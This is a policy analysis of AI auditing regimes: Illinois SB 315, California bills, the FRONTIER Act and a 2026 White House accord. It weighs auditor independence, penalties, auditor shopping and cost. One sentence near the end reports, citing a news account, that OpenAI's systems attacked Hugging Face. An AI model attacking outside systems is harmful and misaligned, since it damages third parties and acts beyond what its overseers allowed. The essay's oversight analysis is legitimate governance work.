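Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 covers standards for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess AI developers and their models. In the original 2025 version, the attorney general would designate these organisations, and developers they certified would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This protection would give developers a reason to volunteer for assessment, but it would also make a mistaken certification more damaging, because injured people would find it harder to win compensation from a developer that should not have been certified.

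AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that California law requires, and the public could report misconduct. Officials would then know which auditors were operating, which they cannot learn from New York City's hiring law. Enrolment wouldn't show that an auditor was competent, but the state could exclude one that had filed false reports, as Gujarat's regulator did.

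Virginia's HB 797 takes a slower route, with a study of independent verification instead of an immediate system for it.

Illinois requires audits but has no one overseeing the auditors. The Californian bills would set up oversight of auditors, but they wouldn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor. A state would need both mandatory audits and oversight of auditors to copy even the basic structure of US financial auditing.

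### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Its full title is the "Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act", and its text dates from 22 July 2026.

The bill's prospects looked poor in the autumn. Duball reported on 30 September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will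 lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Under the Illinois Act, a company may follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Act's audit requirement if the state's emergency management agency designates it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois and that cover incident reporting. The Act sets a clearer condition for this federal substitute than for Illinois's own auditors.

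### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The document is two pages long. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should establish four layers of protection:

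1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
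4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible structure, and most large banks and public companies have something similar. It gives the auditor someone to report to who does not run the company day to day. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

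The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) lists the dates, drawing on the White House's statement.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor and announce a dated plan for its technical controls |
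| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls and try to convene independent directors to check that the company is complying |

The order of these deadlines is awkward, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will judge it against. This could help, since an experienced auditor could point out that a draft standard was too vague to check. But an auditor who helped write the standards would later be judging its own advice.

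As of 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary, and the auditors had no set date to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

### What the accord leaves open

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The criticism is accurate, although Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter qualifications would probably bring her company work and keep out some of its rivals.

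The signatories also have to decide which organisations count towards their commitments. OpenAI counts its four embedded assessors, although the subjects it gave them do not include biological or chemical weapons. METR does not describe its earlier work as auditing. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both auditing and evaluation, but if a company hires an evaluator to study one danger, nobody will have assessed whether the rest of its controls work.

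The accord does not require the auditor to publish anything either. The board committee would receive the findings, but customers and the public might learn only that an audit took place.

Defenders of the White House accord present it as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do", and the accord raises the possibility of turning its measures into law. It may also bring outside auditors into companies that have been less open to them, such as Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The first auditors under the accord should start work about a year before those in Illinois.

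The accord could not replace the Illinois law in its present form, because it has no standard for reporting safety incidents.

### The schemes compared

| | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays the checker? | No outside auditor required | The developer | The developer |
| What may the checker see? | Officials receive incident reports and public documents | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Not specified |
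| Against which criteria? | The law's disclosure duties and the developer's own framework | The same | The developer's own controls |
| Who checks the checker? | Not applicable | Nobody | Nobody, though a board committee receives the auditor's report |
| What follows a bad finding? | Fines of up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Publication, and possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The company should fix the problem |

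### Are there enough auditors?

On 3 December, six companies agreed to find an auditor within four weeks. Very few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and several of those already work with Anthropic or OpenAI. Accounting firms have plenty of staff but struggled to assess recommender systems under the EU's platform law, and frontier models are probably harder to assess.

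Supporters of compulsory audits reply that firms will train people once there is steady demand. Desai cites an early example, a joint service from the AICPA (the US accountants' professional body) and AIUC (a company that certifies AI agents). It combines an established way of examining a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. She argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have part of the expertise needed. The Illinois law gives the market about 18 months to bring the two groups together, which is much more realistic than the accord's timetable.

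At first, the shortage will limit what an audit can establish, perhaps to little more than the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues describe.

### Auditing before the criteria exist

Critics also object that experts don't agree on what makes a model safe. Illinois largely avoids this problem by having auditors check companies against their own promises, which is why developer A could pass so easily.

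The criteria could become stricter without a new law. Illinois requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If a standards body published a credible test for biological risk, a developer that ignored it would have to explain why in public, and an auditor would have a firmer standard to cite. For now, the companies that signed the accord have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which means the people who know the subject best would be writing tests their own companies have to pass.

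The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, joined the debate two days after the signing with *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to the people building AI. The board has experience judging a company that also pays for its work, and it may have an interest in doing more work of this kind.

### The cost

In a hypothetical audit where ten specialists worked for six months and each cost $400,000 a year, the total would be $2 million. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The bigger burden may be on the company's own safety staff, who would have to spend time answering the auditor's questions instead of testing models.

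Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork" of state laws, and if more states follow Illinois, a company might have to satisfy several auditors. The shared template reduces that risk, because one audit could serve several states that use the same definitions. Smaller developers are exempt. Desai warns that if AI assurance in general becomes too expensive for smaller firms, part of the market will go unchecked.

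The same example shows a weakness in the penalties. A company that refused a $2 million audit would risk a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation, so breaking the law could be cheaper than obeying it. The $3 million maximum for later violations corrects this from the second year. Few well-known developers would want the publicity of openly refusing, but a company with something serious to hide might accept it.

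### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Illinois lets a developer change auditors every year without giving a reason. Under the EU's platform law, X replaced the auditor that had criticised it, and the Illinois Act would not prevent a developer from doing the same.

The wording on publication may give companies an easier way to avoid publishing a bad audit. The 30 days start when the company receives the audit report, so a company that saw an unfavorable draft could try to end the contract before the auditor delivered the final version, then hire someone else. The Act doesn't require it to tell anyone about the first auditor.

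Financial regulation has a partial remedy for companies that look for a more sympathetic auditor. When a US public company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within days and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. Illinois could adopt a similar rule at almost no cost. Companies could still switch, but investors and officials would know when to be suspicious.

### False comfort

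The most serious worry is that an audit could make people trust a company more than the evidence warrants. A customer who reads that a developer "substantially complied" with a safety law may well conclude that the model is safe. Desai warns that readers can mistake narrow findings for a general endorsement. In New York City's hiring audits, some verdicts have already sounded confident even though the data behind them were thin.

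Some critics think that voluntary audits could also delay stronger measures, because a government that can point to an auditor would feel less pressure to act. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in remarks that Duball quotes, that the only way to reduce the risks is "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers.

Supporters answer that the alternative is to trust the companies' unaudited reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the change a move from transparency to verification. The supporters' argument is stronger for Illinois than for the accord, which may give readers no account of the audit to judge. The Illinois auditor has to disclose the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed, so readers can discount an audit that consisted mainly of reading policies.

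### What the first audits would have to show

Nobody has yet completed an audit under either arrangement. Illinois's first reports should appear in 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing them. The framework duty starts the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would at first have no past compliance with the Illinois rules to examine. Developers that already follow California's law will have earlier records to show.

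A run of clean reports would prove little. If each of six developers had a one-in-three chance of materially departing from its framework during the year, the chance that all six complied would be only about 9%. Six clean reports would therefore suggest either that the companies were more careful than that or that the auditors had missed something, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

Audit reports would be more convincing if they described specific failures, such as a company testing an earlier version of a model than the one it released, or managers ignoring a warning. Duball mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the security of its models months before its systems attacked Hugging Face. An auditor with access to the company's internal messages could have found those concerns, but one who read only the framework and the test results might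 have missed them.

It would also help to know how often a second audit team reaches the same conclusion. From January 2027, large developers must pay Illinois a fee, which the pre-enactment text describes as a share of the cost of administering the Act. If lawmakers let the state spend some of that money on repeat audits, officials could choose one developer at random each year and have another team re-examine a few of its release decisions. With so few developers, estimating a rate of false passes would take years, but auditors would know from the start that someone else might check the same evidence.
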